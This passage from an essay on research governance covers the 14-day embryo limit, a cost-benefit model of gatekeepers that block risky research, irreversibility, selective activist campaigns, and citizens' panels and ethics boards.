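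Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, made a secular criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She pointed out that scientists began asking for an extension once the limit started to constrain them, that they stand to gain most from a change, and that the public relies on them to describe its benefits. She thought their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now looked exaggerated.

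The American bioethicist Ben Hurlbut accepts that longer experiments on human embryos would probably produce discoveries, but does not think this justifies removing an ethical boundary (许, 2026, *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*). Doctors, for example, may not destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person agrees and the knowledge would be valuable.

Smajdor and the Lozier Institute are right that the pressure to move the limit grew when it began to restrict research. But the limit has had a practical effect, because British scientists have had to stop at 14 days for about a decade since they learned how to grow embryos for longer. The Lozier Institute goes too far when it also blames the limit for embryonic stem cells. Thomson derived them from embryos about five days old in Wisconsin, where British law did not apply.

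### When a gatekeeper that errs often is worth having

When people disagree about whether research is dangerous rather than whether it is morally wrong, a gatekeeper can err by blocking safe research or by permitting dangerous research. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists propose 100 projects. Ninety-nine are safe and would each bring benefits worth $10 million. The other has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $100 billion, so its expected cost is $1 billion. A gatekeeper blocks 30 of the safe projects and has a 60 per cent chance of blocking the dangerous one.

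The gatekeeper costs society $300 million in benefits but prevents an expected $600 million in harm, so it is worth having even though about 98 per cent of the projects it blocks are safe. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected harm prevented | Benefits lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million gain |
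| The accident would cost $10 billion | $60 million | $300 million | $240 million loss |
| The same smaller accident, but blocked safe projects restart later and lose only a tenth of their value | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million gain |
| The original accident, but only a 5 per cent chance of blocking the dangerous project | $50 million | $300 million | $250 million loss |

The gatekeeper's value also depends on leakage, the movement of blocked projects elsewhere. If three-quarters of all the blocked projects moved, the harm prevented and the benefits lost would both shrink by three-quarters, so the gatekeeper would still do some good. But if only the dangerous project was likely to move, the harm prevented would fall to $150 million and the gatekeeper would do more harm than good.

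In practice nobody knows these numbers, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate them. Scientists may promise cures, and campaigners can justify blocking almost any research by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The calculation also can't settle the dispute over embryo research, because the two sides disagree about whether each experiment involves a death.

### Harm that cannot be undone

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that the likely arrival of better information is an extra reason to wait before doing something irreversible. A mirror bacterium that spread through the world's soil might be impossible to remove, whereas scientists could still start the research in ten years if it turned out to be safe. The argument is weaker for a crop that farmers could stop planting. For AI, it applies more to a system that might be impossible to shut down than to a chatbot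 that a company can withdraw.

Blocking research can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die before a delayed treatment arrives, and scientists who leave a field may not return. A ban can also prevent the experiments that would show whether the danger is real. A moratorium with a review date is therefore usually easier to defend than a permanent ban, if someone does the safety research in the meantime.

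### What offends and what endangers

The last row of the table shows what happens when a gatekeeper mostly objects to the wrong projects. Many groups campaign against research that offends their members, which is not necessarily the most dangerous research. The conservative Christians who listed NIH grants for scrutiny in 2003 chose studies of sexual behaviour and drug use, some of which might have helped prevent HIV infections.

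Environmental groups have been selective about what they oppose, too. For decades plant breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then kept the useful plants. In 2004 a committee of the American National Academies judged this method more likely than genetic engineering to cause unintended genetic changes. Yet it has provoked far less protest than genetic engineering, and Europe exempted most of the plants it produces from its GM rules.

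Campaigners also choose targets they can beat. Philippine opponents stopped Golden Rice, which had no farmers' lobby behind it, but hardly slowed GM corn, which many farmers already grew. Choosing targets this way is a sensible use of a small budget, but the research campaigners stop may simply be the research with the weakest defenders.

A group that objects to only some dangerous research can still be useful. White Coat Waste, for example, helped people worried about pandemics when it attacked grants for animal experiments. But giving such a group a veto would be a poor way to keep research safe, because nobody would be checking the dangerous research that its members didn't mind.

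### A voice without a veto

Governments can consult outsiders without letting them decide. In the United States, agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule. Anyone can reply, but Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) studied about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies changed the rules to suit businesses but apparently not other commenters. An agency can also exclude the main objection from the start, as the NIH did in 2009 when it set aside comments opposing all embryonic stem-cell research.

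Organisers of citizens' panels try to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. For the review of the 14-day limit, organisers brought together about 100 people who broadly reflected the British population, and held separate discussions with 129 people from 21 groups. The panel met six times in early 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, according to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research*.

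The organisers did not ask participants to vote on a policy. Most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, and they regarded the ability to feel pain as a line that research must not cross. The Nuffield Council then recommended a fixed limit rather than leaving each case to the regulator. It also considered 56 days, which had less public support. The panel may therefore have influenced the choice of a fixed limit, but because its members disagreed about the number, the experts had to choose it.

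Officials can also ignore what they hear. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on GM crops, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain. The government still approved a GM maize in principle the next year, though the manufacturer soon withdrew it. The government had some reason to discount the result, because the respondents had chosen to take part and were more hostile to GM crops than the general public.

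Company ethics boards have had even less independence. Green (2021) found in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that ethics boards at technology companies lacked the authority to veto projects. In 2020, the human-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, because it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

Outsiders have had more influence when someone with power agreed beforehand to wait for their advice. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city halted the riskier experiments while the residents' board did its work, and the council then adopted the board's safeguards. Harvard's geoengineering team promised not to fly without its advisory committee's approval, which gave the committee close to a veto. These are only two cases, and nobody appears to have tested whether such panels are better than expert regulators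 at telling dangerous research from safe.
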